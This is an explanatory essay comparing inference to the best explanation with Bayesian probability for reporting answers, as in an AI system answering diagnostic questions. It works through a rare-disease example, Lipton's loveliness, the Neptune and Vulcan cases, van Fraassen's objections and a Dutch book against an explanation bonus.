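# Should AI Systems Report the Best Explanation or the Most Probable Conclusion?

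## What it means to report an explanation or a probability

Inference to the best explanation (IBE), or abduction, means concluding that a hypothesis is true, or probably true, because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. A Bayesian reasoner instead works out how probable each hypothesis is, based on how probable it was before the evidence came in and how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The two methods often lead to the same hypothesis. When they don't, anyone answering from the evidence must decide which result to report, and so must anyone designing an AI system to answer people's questions about their symptoms or broken software.

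Medicine shows the disagreement well because doctors have reasons to use both methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), physicians tend to choose the hypothesis that best explains the patient's symptoms. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* quotes an old medical maxim that hoofbeats should make one think of horses, not zebras.

### A diagnosis worked through

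Suppose a patient has certain symptoms. A rare disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and produces these symptoms in 90% of people who have it. A common illness affects 1 in 50 and produces them in 5% of people who have it. All other causes together produce them in 5 of every 10,000 people. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume nobody has two of these causes at once.

In a population of a million, 100 people have the rare disease, and 90 of them have the symptoms. Another 20,000 have the common illness, and 1,000 of them have the symptoms. A further 500 people have the symptoms from something else. Of the 1,590 people with the symptoms, about 6% have the rare disease, 63% have the common illness, and 31% have something else. Yet the rare disease fits the symptoms far better, because 90% of people with it have them, compared with 5% of people with the common illness.

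Each hypothesis brings two numbers to this calculation. Its prior, or base rate, is how probable it is before anyone considers the evidence at hand, and often comes from how common such cases are. Its likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The result is the posterior, which is how probable the hypothesis is once the evidence has come in. Bayes' rule connects them. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

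P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "given". P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, which here is 0.00159, the sum of the three products in the table. Because every hypothesis's prior times likelihood is divided by the same P(E), the posteriors are proportional to prior times likelihood.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
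| Rare disease | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.00009 | about 6% |
| Common illness | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 | about 63% |
| All other causes | – | – | 0.0005 | about 31% |

Textbooks usually teach the rule with laboratory tests, but it works the same way for symptoms, and *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses* applied it to them. The word "likelihood" is confusing here. In ordinary English, the likelihood of the rare disease would be the 6% chance that the patient has it, but in statistics it is the 90% chance of the symptoms given the disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) rightly calls the term "unfortunate, but now unavoidable".

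The rare disease fits the symptoms better but is less probable than the common illness. The symptoms are 18 times as likely with the rare disease (0.90 against 0.05), but that disease is 200 times as rare. If it affected 1 person in 900, the two would be equally probable given the symptoms. In a region where it affected 1 in 500, its posterior probability would be about 55%, and both methods would select it.

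In one good sense, the symptoms are still stronger evidence for the rare disease. They multiply its probability by more than 560, from 0.01% to nearly 6%, while they multiply the probability of the common illness by about 31. Philosophers call the amount by which evidence raises a hypothesis's probability incremental evidence, and distinguish it from total evidence, which is the resulting probability. A drug test example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* shows how much the two can differ. In a population where 3% use heroin, a randomly chosen man tests positive on a test that correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of non-users. The result makes it more than seven times as probable that he is a user, but that probability is still only about 23%. Mistaking the size of the increase for the final probability is one way to commit base-rate neglect,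 which means giving the prior too little weight. In *Medical student syndrome*, Clarkson and Paruk (2026) reported base-rate neglect among medical students.

The 63% is only as good as the numbers behind it, and those can be hard to get outside a made-up example. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* describes a survey in which physicians read the same account of a 58-year-old woman with chest pain and put the probability of a heart attack anywhere from 1% to 99%. There is also more than one way to measure how common a disease is. *Common things are common, but what is common?* argues that diagnosis should use incidence, the rate of new cases, rather than prevalence, the share of people who have the disease at a given time. The two differ a good deal for a disease that lasts for decades. Someone who reports a probability has therefore made judgements too, mostly about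 the prior.

### What "best explanation" can mean

Whether the rare disease is the best explanation of the symptoms depends on what "best" means. The textbook rule for inference to the best explanation (IBE) is to infer the truth of whichever candidate best explains the evidence, but the *Abduction* entry notes that "best explanation" has no straightforward interpretation. People use the phrase for the hypothesis that fits the evidence best, the one that would give the most understanding, or the one that is most probable.

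The hypothesis that fits best is the one with the highest likelihood. Mitchell, in *Bayesian Learning*, a chapter of the 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, calls this the maximum likelihood hypothesis, and calls the one with the highest posterior the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, hypothesis. The two are the same if all the hypotheses are equally probable to begin with. They differ in the medical case only because its priors are so unequal.

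Understanding is harder to define. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, gave the standard vocabulary for it. The loveliness of an explanation is how much understanding it would provide if it were correct, and its likeliness is how probable it is. (Likeliness is therefore a posterior probability, not a "likelihood" in the statistician's sense.) Lipton's example is the old joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power". This explanation is very likely to be correct but explains almost nothing. It also fits the evidence about as well as anything could, since a substance with the power to put people to sleep can be expected to do so. A hypothesis can therefore fit the evidence very well and be highly probable but have almost no loveliness.

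Lipton suggested that an explanation is plausibly lovelier if it covers more kinds of phenomena, covers them more precisely, gives a mechanism, unifies things that seemed unrelated, or simplifies the overall picture. He also noted that people often want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and that a good answer cites a cause that made the difference. Untreated syphilis can explain why Smith, and not Jones, developed paresis (a form of partial paralysis) if Jones never had syphilis, but not why Smith developed it and Doe didn't if Doe also had untreated syphilis. The common illness in the medical case has the same weakness. Nineteen out of twenty people who have it never get these symptoms, so naming it doesn't explain why this patient did. The rare disease leaves much less unexplained. It is probably the lovelier explanation as well as the better fit, though we can't tell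 from the numbers alone, because loveliness also depends on what the disease does in the body and how much else it would account for.

Lipton thought that defining "best" as "most probable" would make IBE nearly empty. He compared it to saying that great chefs prepare the tastiest meals, which may be true but doesn't help anyone learn to cook. He instead defended inference to the loveliest explanation, because he thought loveliness is a guide to likeliness.

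Computer scientists have had to face the same ambiguity, because a program needs exact instructions. Much of their work on it concerns Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables and the probabilities that link them. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (2014) presents a method that scores each candidate by a generalized Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if the candidate is true divided by its probability if the candidate is false. In the medical case, the rare disease scores about 600 and the common illness about 83, so the method would rank the rare disease first. An older query, the "most probable explanation", returns the most probable complete scenario, which gives a value to every variable. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) compares the two in a small medical network. There, the most probable scenario includes whether the patient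 has visited Asia, while the most relevant explanation for shortness of breath is just bronchitis. Smoking is also a probable cause, but it is not the most relevant one.

Schupbach, in *On the Logical Structure of Best Explanations*, argues that neither fit nor posterior probability is a good measure of explanatory goodness when candidates differ in how much they assert. Fit rewards any added detail that makes the evidence more likely, however improbable the detail is. If some gene variant would raise the chance of the symptoms from 90% to 91%, "the rare disease plus the variant" beats "the rare disease", even if almost nobody has the variant. Posterior probability favors vague hypotheses instead. "The rare disease or the common illness" has a posterior of about 69%, which is higher than either alone, and "some cause or other" has a posterior of 100%. Schupbach prefers a measure in between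 that in effect multiplies the likelihood by the square root of the prior, so a low prior counts against a hypothesis, but less than it does in Bayes' rule. In the medical case this gives 0.009 for the rare disease and 0.007 for the common illness, so the rare disease still wins, but by much less than on fit alone.

Much of the dispute between explanation and probability disappears at this point. Suppose one doctor calls the rare disease the best explanation and another insists on the common illness. They may agree about every number in the table but use "best" to refer to different columns. If so, they disagree only about words. Two real disagreements could remain. They might disagree about whether the loveliness of a hypothesis is a reason to think it more probable than the frequencies suggest. They might also agree on everything about the patient but disagree about what to tell her.

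### The leading hypothesis and the most probable answer

A system that reports what is most probable must still choose between the most probable hypothesis and the most probable conclusion, because the two can differ. Suppose three hypotheses about tomorrow's weather have posteriors of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first predicts a dry day and the other two predict rain. A forecaster who relies only on the leading hypothesis will say "dry", but rain is the better forecast because its probability is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The numbers come from Mitchell's example of classifying a new case as positive or negative. The general method is to weight each hypothesis's prediction by its posterior and choose the conclusion with the largest total. Mitchell adds that no other method using the same hypotheses and priors can do better on average.

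The most probable conclusion is the answer with the highest probability after counting all the hypotheses under consideration and reserving some probability for those nobody has considered. In the medical case, the row for all other causes holds that reserved probability. Without that row, the probability of the common illness would rise from 63% to about 92% on the same evidence.

Which hypothesis is most probable can also depend on how finely the hypotheses are divided. Suppose laboratories learn to distinguish twelve equally common strains of the common illness, all producing the symptoms at the same rate. Each strain now has a posterior of about 5.2%. The rare disease has about 5.7%, so it becomes the most probable single hypothesis if the other causes are divided just as finely. Nothing about the patient has changed, and the probability that she has some strain of the common illness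 is still 63%.

If the leading hypothesis in the weather example, which has a probability of 0.4, were also the best explanation, anyone who used IBE to infer it would be accepting something more likely false than true. McCain and Poston (2019), in *Dispelling the Disjunction Objection to Explanatory Inference*, named this the Disjunction Objection and argued that it fails. Defenders of IBE commonly reply that one should infer the best explanation only when it is also good enough, and this hypothesis presumably is not.

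However, Mitchell notes that when every question is answered with its most probable conclusion, the resulting predictions need not match any hypothesis on the list. If the forecast also covered wind and overnight cold, the hypothesis at 0.4 might predict a dry, windy day and a cold night. Of the other two, at 0.3 each, one might predict rain and cold without wind, and the other rain and wind with a mild night. Rain then has a probability of 0.6, wind 0.7 and cold 0.7, so each is the most probable answer to its own question. But no hypothesis predicts all three together, so on these hypotheses the probability of getting all three is zero. Someone planning a whole day, or a doctor treating a whole patient, may therefore need a single coherent account as well as the separate probabilities.

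An AI system could broadly do one of three things. It could report the explanation, telling the patient about the rare disease because it would best account for her symptoms. It could report the probability, telling her that she most likely has the common illness, with a probability of 63%. Or it could report both and let one govern the other. The probabilities could determine what the answer asserts, with the explanation used to make sense of it or to suggest which test to run next. Alternatively, the quality of the explanation could help set the probabilities.

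## The case for inferring the best explanation

Much everyday reasoning has no statistics to draw on, unlike the medical example, where someone had already counted the patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Tim and Harry, who ended their friendship after a terrible row. When you hear that someone has seen them jogging together, you conclude that they have made up. You reach this conclusion without statistics, because a reconciliation would explain the jogging better than anything else you can think of. If you then learn that they are former business partners with money still to settle, your conclusion looks much weaker, because the jogging now has another good explanation.

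Defenders of IBE think that people often reason this way, in science and in daily life, and that much of this reasoning is good.

### Harman's proposal

Gilbert Harman named this kind of inference in "The Inference to the Best Explanation" (1965). Several hypotheses might explain the same evidence, so he required the reasoner to be able to reject the rivals before concluding that the best one is true. His examples include a detective who decides that the butler did it and a scientist who infers that atoms exist.

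Scientists had argued this way long before Harman. Darwin thought a false theory could hardly explain so many kinds of facts as well as natural selection did. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén, 2024) credits Harman with making the comparison between rival hypotheses explicit. For example, Lavoisier's theory explains why nothing burns in a vacuum, since burning needs oxygen and a vacuum has none. The older phlogiston theory explains it too, because it holds that a burning object releases a substance into the surrounding air, and a vacuum has no air to receive it. We can't choose between the two theories by considering only whether each would account for the evidence.

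*Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a chapter on Harman's 1965 paper, points out that he remarked only in passing on science and on what makes an explanation better. He mainly wanted to show that generalizing from observed cases is itself a kind of IBE. Someone who has seen many elephants, all of them gray, may conclude that all elephants are gray if that would best explain the observations. If the observed elephants all came from one herd, a family trait might explain their color just as well, and the conclusion would no longer follow.

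Harman mentioned that one explanation might be better than another because it is simpler, more plausible, explains more, or is less ad hoc (less obviously invented to fit the facts), but he said he would not discuss the problem further. Including "more plausible" is awkward because it sounds a lot like "more probable to begin with". A doctor who counts plausibility as part of explanatory merit will mark the rare disease down for being rare, and may well call the common illness the best explanation. Giving plausibility more weight therefore reduces how much the conclusions of IBE and Bayes' rule can differ.

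### When the best is good enough

Sometimes every available explanation is poor, so the textbook rule for IBE is wrong to always require an inference. Lipton (1993) gives an analogy in *Is the Best Good Enough?*: knowing only that Jones is the fastest miler in Britain is no reason to believe that he will win the Olympics. Practical decisions also need more than a ranking. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work, not just that it is more likely to work than any other drug.

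Alan Musgrave proposed in 1988 that the best explanation must also be satisfactory. Lipton suggested that the view would be more accurately called "Inference to the Best Explanation if the Best is Sufficiently Good". There is no settled standard for "sufficiently good". One obvious threshold would be a probability above one half, but checking whether a hypothesis passes it requires estimating the probability, and one could simply report that estimate.

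Lipton's later statement of the rule also limits it to explanations that compete. Walker (2008), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Science*, unintentionally shows why this limit is hard to apply. In May 2008 British retail sales rose by more than in any month since comparable records began in 1986, although the economy was in trouble. Of the four explanations offered by a newspaper's economics editor, Walker treats as the best the one that shoppers were having a last fling before hard times. Walker sets aside another, a spell of warm weather, because sales had risen more than they usually do in a warm spring. But the weather and the last fling could both have raised sales, so preferring one is no reason to reject the other. Harman himself, in *Competition for Evidential Support*, said that when hypotheses compete was an unsolved problem for IBE, and noted that competitors need not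 contradict each other. The medical example avoided this problem only by assuming that nobody has two of the causes at once.

### Lipton's two stages

Lipton's *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991; second edition 2004) contains the most influential version of the view. In his account, the reasoner first generates a short list of hypotheses and then selects one. Lipton thought that explanatory considerations guide both stages.

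Harman had not discussed where the candidates come from, and the philosopher Carl Hempel thought there could be no rules for inventing them. Yet people's lists are clearly very selective. Suppose you find sandal prints on an empty beach. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz points out that the laws of physics also permit cows in sandals, a freak pattern of wind, or the radioactive decay of foot-shaped patches of sand. Schurz supposes that the mind scans millions of such scenarios unconsciously and lets only the plausible ones through. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* objects that there is no evidence for this, and that a beachcomber who has never heard of radioactive decay cannot have ruled it out. On either account, what people already believe does much of the sorting. Very improbable hypotheses mostly never reach the list, so someone who never thinks about a base rate may still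 be making some use of one. (The true hypothesis may not reach the list either, which is the basis of van Fraassen's "bad lot" objection.)

At the second stage, the reasoner picks the explanation that would give the most understanding, since Lipton held that loveliness is a guide to likeliness. Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, remarks that Lipton's view is only a modest revision of Harman's. Unlike a rule to infer whatever is most probable, which Lipton considered nearly empty, his claim could be false. It would be false if lovely explanations were generally improbable, or if scientists judged them probable on some other ground and their loveliness was a by-product.

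Lipton's book adds fit with background belief to the virtues already described. Each virtue has some intuitive connection with truth, but the virtues are hard to apply together. Lipton admitted that no analysis of simplicity is uncontroversial, and that an explanation can look simple in one formulation and complex in another. Experiments also suggest that people overrate simple explanations. The virtues can also conflict. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), Norton, a critic of IBE, discusses Paul Thagard's 1978 attempt to define "best" by the variety of facts explained, simplicity, and analogy with accepted explanations. Thagard conceded that explaining a greater variety of facts may take extra assumptions, which make a theory less simple, but he gave no rule for weighing variety against simplicity.

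### The discovery of Neptune

The discovery of Neptune is probably the most popular success story for IBE. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from its predicted orbit. They had based the prediction on Newton's theory of gravitation and the assumption that there were only seven planets. Unless the observations were wrong, at least one of the two had to be false.

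One possible explanation was that Newton's theory was false, but given the theory's long record of success, that did not seem a very good explanation. It was also incomplete without a law that would produce Uranus's deviation and still put the other planets where astronomers saw them. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently proposed instead that an undiscovered eighth planet was pulling on Uranus.

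This explanation did well on most of the virtues. It fit with accepted physics and relied on a known mechanism, gravity. It was precise enough that both men could calculate roughly where the planet should be from the size and timing of the deviations. Its simplicity is less clear, because it added a planet to the solar system, but the alternative was to replace the law of gravity, which applied to every body in the system. In September 1846 Johann Galle, observing in Berlin, found the planet within about a degree of the position Le Verrier had given him.

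The discovery of Neptune appeals to defenders of inference to the best explanation (IBE) because the hypothesis of a new planet first rested on what it would explain, and astronomers then checked it by looking. The vaguer claim that something was disturbing Uranus was more probable, since it could be true in more ways, but it gave astronomers nowhere to point a telescope. A hypothesis that would explain the evidence well can be useful for deciding what to do next, even if it is not yet the most probable conclusion.

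Le Verrier later found that the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun was shifting faster than Newton's theory predicted, by about 45 seconds of arc (an eightieth of a degree) a century. He again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit, and astronomers spent decades looking for a planet they had already named Vulcan, but never found it. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the motion without any special hypothesis, so this time the error was in Newton's theory. The Vulcan explanation had all the virtues of the Neptune explanation, as well as the precedent of Neptune.

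### Two worries about loveliness

One of two objections Lipton raised to his own view is that the loveliness of an explanation seems too subjective to be a guide to anything, since one that gives one person understanding may give another none. He called this Hungerford's objection, after the novelist who wrote that beauty is in the eye of the beholder.

He replied that explanation does vary with the audience, but harmlessly. People who seem to want different explanations of one event are often asking different questions. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. Someone asking about the glass needs a different cause, and both answers can be true. He also argued that good inference itself varies from person to person, because people have different evidence and background beliefs. These replies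 address differences of interest and information, but they do less to address cases where two people ask the same question with the same evidence and still disagree about which answer is lovelier.

Voltaire's objection, named for his satire on the idea that this is the best of all possible worlds, is more serious. It is that even if everyone agreed about which explanations are lovely, we would still need a reason to expect the world to be lovely. Lipton answered with David Hume's argument that no one can justify any form of induction without assuming what they set out to prove. Past observations don't logically guarantee anything about the future, and arguing that induction will work because it has worked so far already uses induction. Lipton concluded that the success of any other inductive method would be just as mysterious as the success of IBE.

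This seems right as a reply to someone who applies general skepticism only to IBE, but it is less helpful to someone choosing between methods. A doctor who reports a 63% probability of the common illness also assumes that future patients will resemble past ones. But once she assumes that and accepts the figures, the 63% follows by arithmetic. The same assumption gives her no reason to trust lovely explanations unless she also has evidence that they have tended to be true.

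Walker, who defends IBE, also found Lipton's replies inadequate. He tried to improve on them with Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which a community of scientists learns its standards from exemplars, or model solutions to past problems. Scientists who share exemplars share a standard of loveliness, so the standard isn't a matter of individual taste. If the exemplars are themselves getting closer to the truth, judging new explanations by them should also lead toward the truth. This step needs an argument that successful science approaches the truth, and Richard Boyd had offered one.

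### The argument from the success of science

Boyd developed his argument in the 1980s. Scientists depend on theories they already accept when they design experiments, assess data and choose between hypotheses. For instance, they use these theories to decide which outside influences to shield an experiment from. These methods keep producing theories that make more accurate predictions. Boyd held that the best explanation of this success is that the background theories are at least approximately true. Since scientists arrived at most of those theories by IBE, he concluded that IBE must be reliable.

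Critics, including Larry Laudan and Arthur Fine, objected that this argument is circular. It is itself an inference to the best explanation, from the success of science to the approximate truth of the background theories, and the dispute is over whether anyone should trust such inferences.

Stathis Psillos replied in 1999 by distinguishing two kinds of circularity. A premise-circular argument includes its conclusion among its premises, so it gives that conclusion no support. A rule-circular argument uses a rule of inference to reach a conclusion about that same rule. Psillos thought this can be acceptable as long as using the rule doesn't guarantee a favorable conclusion about it. He thought Boyd's argument meets this condition because the best explanation of scientific success could have been something other than the truth of the background theories.

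The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this defense with a parody in which a community always infers the worst explanation of its data. Its theories constantly fail. A member then argues that the rule's reliability would be the worst explanation of these failures and so concludes, by the rule, that the rule is reliable. This argument is absurd, and it is rule-circular in the same way as Boyd's.

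Psillos can reply that he also required that there be no reason to distrust the rule, and the community has plenty. But then the question is again whether anyone has reason to distrust IBE. It has led people to false conclusions, such as Vulcan, and no one has said how many of these would justify distrusting it. Psillos accepted that the argument might not persuade a critic, but he thought it could still reassure people who already trust IBE that their position is consistent. That is a modest achievement, and the parody's community could claim consistency too. Even if the argument succeeded, it would mainly support IBE as scientists practice it, with well-tested theories in the background. A layperson's hunch about a set of symptoms doesn't have that support.

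A more direct defense appeals to IBE's track record. Each success, such as the discovery of Neptune, adds some support to the claim that IBE is reliable, much as each black raven supports the claim that all ravens are black. This looks less circular because it uses ordinary generalization from cases. However, Harman's main thesis was that such generalization, when warranted, is itself IBE, so a defender who agrees with him can't present the track record as independent support. The record would also need to include failures, and philosophers who argue this way tend to cite famous successes. A success rate would be more informative, but it would amount to a base rate for lovely explanations, which anyone who had it could put into Bayes' rule.

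### Do explanations do the work?

Norton objects that explanatory merit plays almost no part in the cases people use to support IBE. On his theory of induction, particular facts about the subject determine which conclusions the evidence supports, and no universal rule does. He quotes a similar claim from an earlier paper by Timothy Day and Harold Kincaid: "It is the substantive assumptions that do the real work."

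He finds it significant that many of the usual examples concern human actions. When someone sees boot prints in fresh snow, no one seriously suggests that the snow happened to settle in that shape. The right answer is obvious, and calling it the best explanation adds little. The example of Tim and Harry is less clear, but its conclusion also depends on what people know about friends and rows. In science, the hard part is usually showing that rival explanations fail.

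Lipton's main scientific example was Ignaz Semmelweis's investigation of childbed fever in a Vienna maternity hospital in the 1840s. Far more women died of the fever in one of the hospital's two divisions than in the other. Semmelweis considered overcrowding, diet, rough treatment and "epidemic influences" in the area, but none of these accounted for the difference. He then realized that doctors and students in the worse division were examining women after performing autopsies. When he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution, deaths fell below the level in the other division. Lipton saw this as a search for the best explanation of the contrast. Norton sees it as an almost perfect case of John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which says that if two situations differ in only one respect and the effect occurs in only one of them, that respect is the cause. Semmelweis could have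 followed Mill's method without any view about which explanations are lovely.

Lipton anticipated this kind of challenge. He argued that if scientists generally judge the explanations they find lovely to be likely, the match can't be a coincidence, and that it would be easy to explain if scientists choose hypotheses for their loveliness. Norton's account suggests another source for the match. People may find a hypothesis a satisfying explanation because they already know the facts that support it. Norton says something close to this when he suggests that textbook accounts can create the feeling of a good fit in retrospect.

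In place of the general rule, Norton describes two steps. In the first, scientists prefer one hypothesis to its rivals, either because the evidence contradicts the rivals or because the rivals carry an "evidential debt", meaning that they need further assumptions that no evidence supports. On this account, the Neptune hypothesis began with a debt because no one had seen the planet, and Galle removed the debt by observing it. Le Verrier's explanation of Mercury had the same kind of debt, but no one ever found the missing evidence. This explains the difference between the two cases better than loveliness does. Adams and Le Verrier also had some background support from the start, because astronomers had discovered Uranus only in 1781 and so knew that the solar system could contain planets no one had noticed.

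A defender of IBE can reply that avoiding evidential debt is very close to being "less ad hoc" in Harman's sense, and Norton allows that someone might count his conditions as a thin account of explanation. If so, the dispute is partly about what to call them. Norton's objection still counts against the idea that knowing which hypothesis explains best is enough to know what to believe. It counts less against the weaker claim that looking for a good explanation helps us find out which facts matter, especially when there are no frequencies to consult.

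Norton considers the other step, from preferring a hypothesis to believing it, fragile. Scientists must assume that no other hypothesis would do better, and often they have little to rely on except their confidence that someone would have thought of a better one. In the medical example, the row for all other causes replaces this assumption by giving the unlisted causes a probability of 31%. IBE has no equivalent of that row, unless the requirement that the best explanation be good enough can serve as one.

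## Van Fraassen's objections and the replies to them

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made the best-known objections to IBE, mostly in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). He argued that better explanations say more and are therefore less likely to be true. He also argued that the best explanation anyone has thought of may still be false, and that a person who gives extra probability to good explanations will accept bets that are certain to lose money.

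### More informative theories

Van Fraassen thought it was part of the meaning of "explanation" that a more explanatory theory is also more informative. A theory that says more can go wrong in more ways, so he concluded that explanatory merit can't be a sign of probability. His clearest case is a theory that extends another, repeating everything in it and adding something. If T is the original theory and X is the addition, then

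P(T and X) = P(T) × P(X | T)

P(X | T) is at most 1, so the extended theory is never more probable than the original. This remains true whatever the evidence, because the same equation holds for posteriors. If 1 in 1,000 people with the rare disease has the gene variant that slightly improves the fit, "the rare disease plus the variant" has a posterior of about 0.006%, compared with 6% for "the rare disease".

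*Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers 2011) gives an example in which the longer explanation is also lovelier. A man is carrying a bunch of red roses. The short explanation is that he wants to surprise his girlfriend. The long one is that he wanted to surprise her and bought theatre tickets for *Medea*, then remembered that she loathes Euripides. The theatre wouldn't refund him, and with the few euros he had left he could afford only some roses past their prime. Gijsbers considers the long explanation lovelier because the short one doesn't explain why he isn't carrying a gold ring or an expensive bouquet. But the long explanation includes the short one, so it can't be more probable. Anyone who thought it was would commit the conjunction fallacy of judging "A and B" more probable than "A" alone.

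A defender of IBE can reply that these two stories aren't rivals. Lipton limited the rule to competing explanations, and anyone who accepts the long story also accepts the short one. The choice is whether to believe the extra details, which need evidence of their own.

The equation also doesn't apply when neither theory contains the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light. The two make the same predictions, but special relativity is generally considered the better explanation, mainly because it does without the ether. It is hard to see how special relativity has more ways of being false. Van Fraassen could say that it isn't more informative, but then a theory can explain better without being more informative, which contradicts the premise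 of his argument.

He could instead define the more informative theory as the less probable one. By definition, a more informative theory would then never be more probable, but we would have no reason to think that better explanations are always more informative in that sense. For example, the rare disease fits the symptoms better than the common illness, and if it were common enough, it would also be more probable.

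### The best of a bad lot

A bad lot is a set of candidate hypotheses that does not contain the true one. Someone who always infers the best candidate will choose a false one whenever the lot is bad, however carefully she compares them. Van Fraassen argued that to trust this rule, we would have to believe that people are predisposed to think of the right explanation. He found that implausible, since people hardly ever consider all the possible explanations. When Le Verrier proposed the planet Vulcan to explain Mercury's motion, nobody had thought of general relativity, so astronomers could not have found the right explanation by comparing the ones they had.

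Defenders of IBE mostly accept this much. Gijsbers reports a consensus that the simple rule fails, and notes that Lipton and Psillos agreed even though both wrote replies to van Fraassen. In those replies they defended the claim that science often finds the truth, and Psillos argued that scientists often have good reason to think the true theory is on their list. Gijsbers objects that a rule is not correct if it works only under conditions it doesn't state. Some events may also have no true explanation. If nothing explains why a radioactive atom decayed at one moment rather than another, every list of explanations for that timing is a bad lot.

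One repair is to add "none of these" to the list, so that one of the candidates has to be true. Lipton proposed something similar in 1993. But "none of these" explains almost nothing. Suppose a physicist is comparing special relativity with Lorentz's theory and adds "neither is true" as a third candidate. The third candidate makes no definite predictions, so she can hardly say how well it explains the data. A ranking by explanatory merit would put it last even if it were true.

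"None of these" fits more easily into a Bayesian calculation, but someone has to supply a number for it. If other causes produced the patient's symptoms ten times as often, the probability of the common illness would drop from 63% to about 16%. Doctors may be able to count such cases, but in a new field of research the number would be a guess.

The second repair is Musgrave and Lipton's requirement that the best explanation also be "good enough". There is no agreed standard for "good enough", and the requirement only protects against a bad lot when the explanations in it look bad. The hypothesis that a planet, Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit was a good explanation by the usual criteria, but it was false.

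The Dutch philosopher Theo Kuipers proposed drawing a weaker conclusion instead. If one hypothesis explains the evidence better than the others, he would infer only that it is closer to the truth than they are. That conclusion can be correct even if all the hypotheses are false, so it doesn't require us to be especially good at thinking of the right one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the bad lot objection has no force against rules of this kind. But such rules require an account of what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another, and their conclusions are often too weak to act on. A patient who learns only that the common illness is closer to the truth than the rare disease still doesn't know whether to start treatment.

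Bayes' rule also supports a comparative conclusion, that the common illness is about 11 times as probable as the rare disease, whether or not the table has a row for other causes. This ratio also holds in a bad lot, where the true cause isn't among the candidates. It also doesn't tell the patient how probable either condition is.

Park (2023) argues in *The Supremacy of IBE over Bayesian Conditionalization* that the bad lot is a problem for Bayesians too. He has a point, because someone who leaves out the true hypothesis and has no catch-all hypothesis for other causes gives the truth no probability, and further evidence about the hypotheses they did include can't correct that.

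### The bets against an explanation bonus

Van Fraassen's third objection is to an explanation bonus, which is extra probability given to the best explanation on top of what Bayes' rule gives it. He sketched a rule with such a bonus in order to attack it. The philosopher Igor Douven later made the rule precise and defended it:

New P(Hᵢ) = [P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) + f(Hᵢ, E)] / Σⱼ [P(Hⱼ) × P(E | Hⱼ) + f(Hⱼ, E)]

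The bonus f is a fixed amount for the hypothesis that best explains the evidence and zero for the others. If several hypotheses tie for best, they share it. Dividing by the sum over all the hypotheses makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the bonus is always zero, the formula is Bayes' rule.

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 40% of the time. The toss comes up heads. Prior times likelihood is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for coin A and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for coin B, so Bayes' rule gives coin A a probability of 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. Coin A is also the better explanation of heads. If we add a bonus of 0.4 to its prior times likelihood for that reason, its probability becomes 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 0.8.

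Van Fraassen argued that a bonus of zero adds nothing to Bayes' rule, and that any other bonus leaves the person who uses it open to a Dutch book. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person accepting them but together guarantee a loss. In *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, Pettigrew (2021) traces the argument to a seminar David Lewis gave at Princeton in the 1970s. In the coin example, three bets are enough to make a Dutch book. The last three columns show what the person who uses the bonus gains or loses.

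| Bet | Coin A, heads | Coin B, heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the toss, she sells for 2/3 a ticket that pays 1 if the coin is A. Tails cancels the sale. | −0.333 | +0.667 | 0 |
| 2. Before the toss, she pays 0.08 for a ticket that pays 2/15 if the coin lands heads. | +0.053 | +0.053 | −0.08 |
| 3. If the coin lands heads, she then pays 0.80 for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin is A. | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
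| Total | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

She considers a bet fair if its price equals the payout times her probability of winning. The first bet is fair because, before the toss, her probability for coin A given heads is 2/3. The second is fair because her probability for heads is 0.6, and 0.6 × 2/15 = 0.08. The third is fair because, by then, the bonus has raised her probability for coin A to 0.8. If the coin lands heads, she has sold a ticket for 2/3 and bought it back for 0.80, and the second bet makes up only part of the difference. If it lands tails, she loses the price of the second bet. A bookmaker who knows her rule could arrange these bets without knowing more about the coin than she does.

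Douven suggested that she could foresee the loss and refuse the last bet. Pettigrew replies that this doesn't help. After heads she puts the probability of coin A at 0.8, so if the bookmaker made the ticket slightly cheaper, she would expect to profit from buying it, even counting her earlier bets. To refuse it, she would have to stop acting on the probability the bonus gave her.

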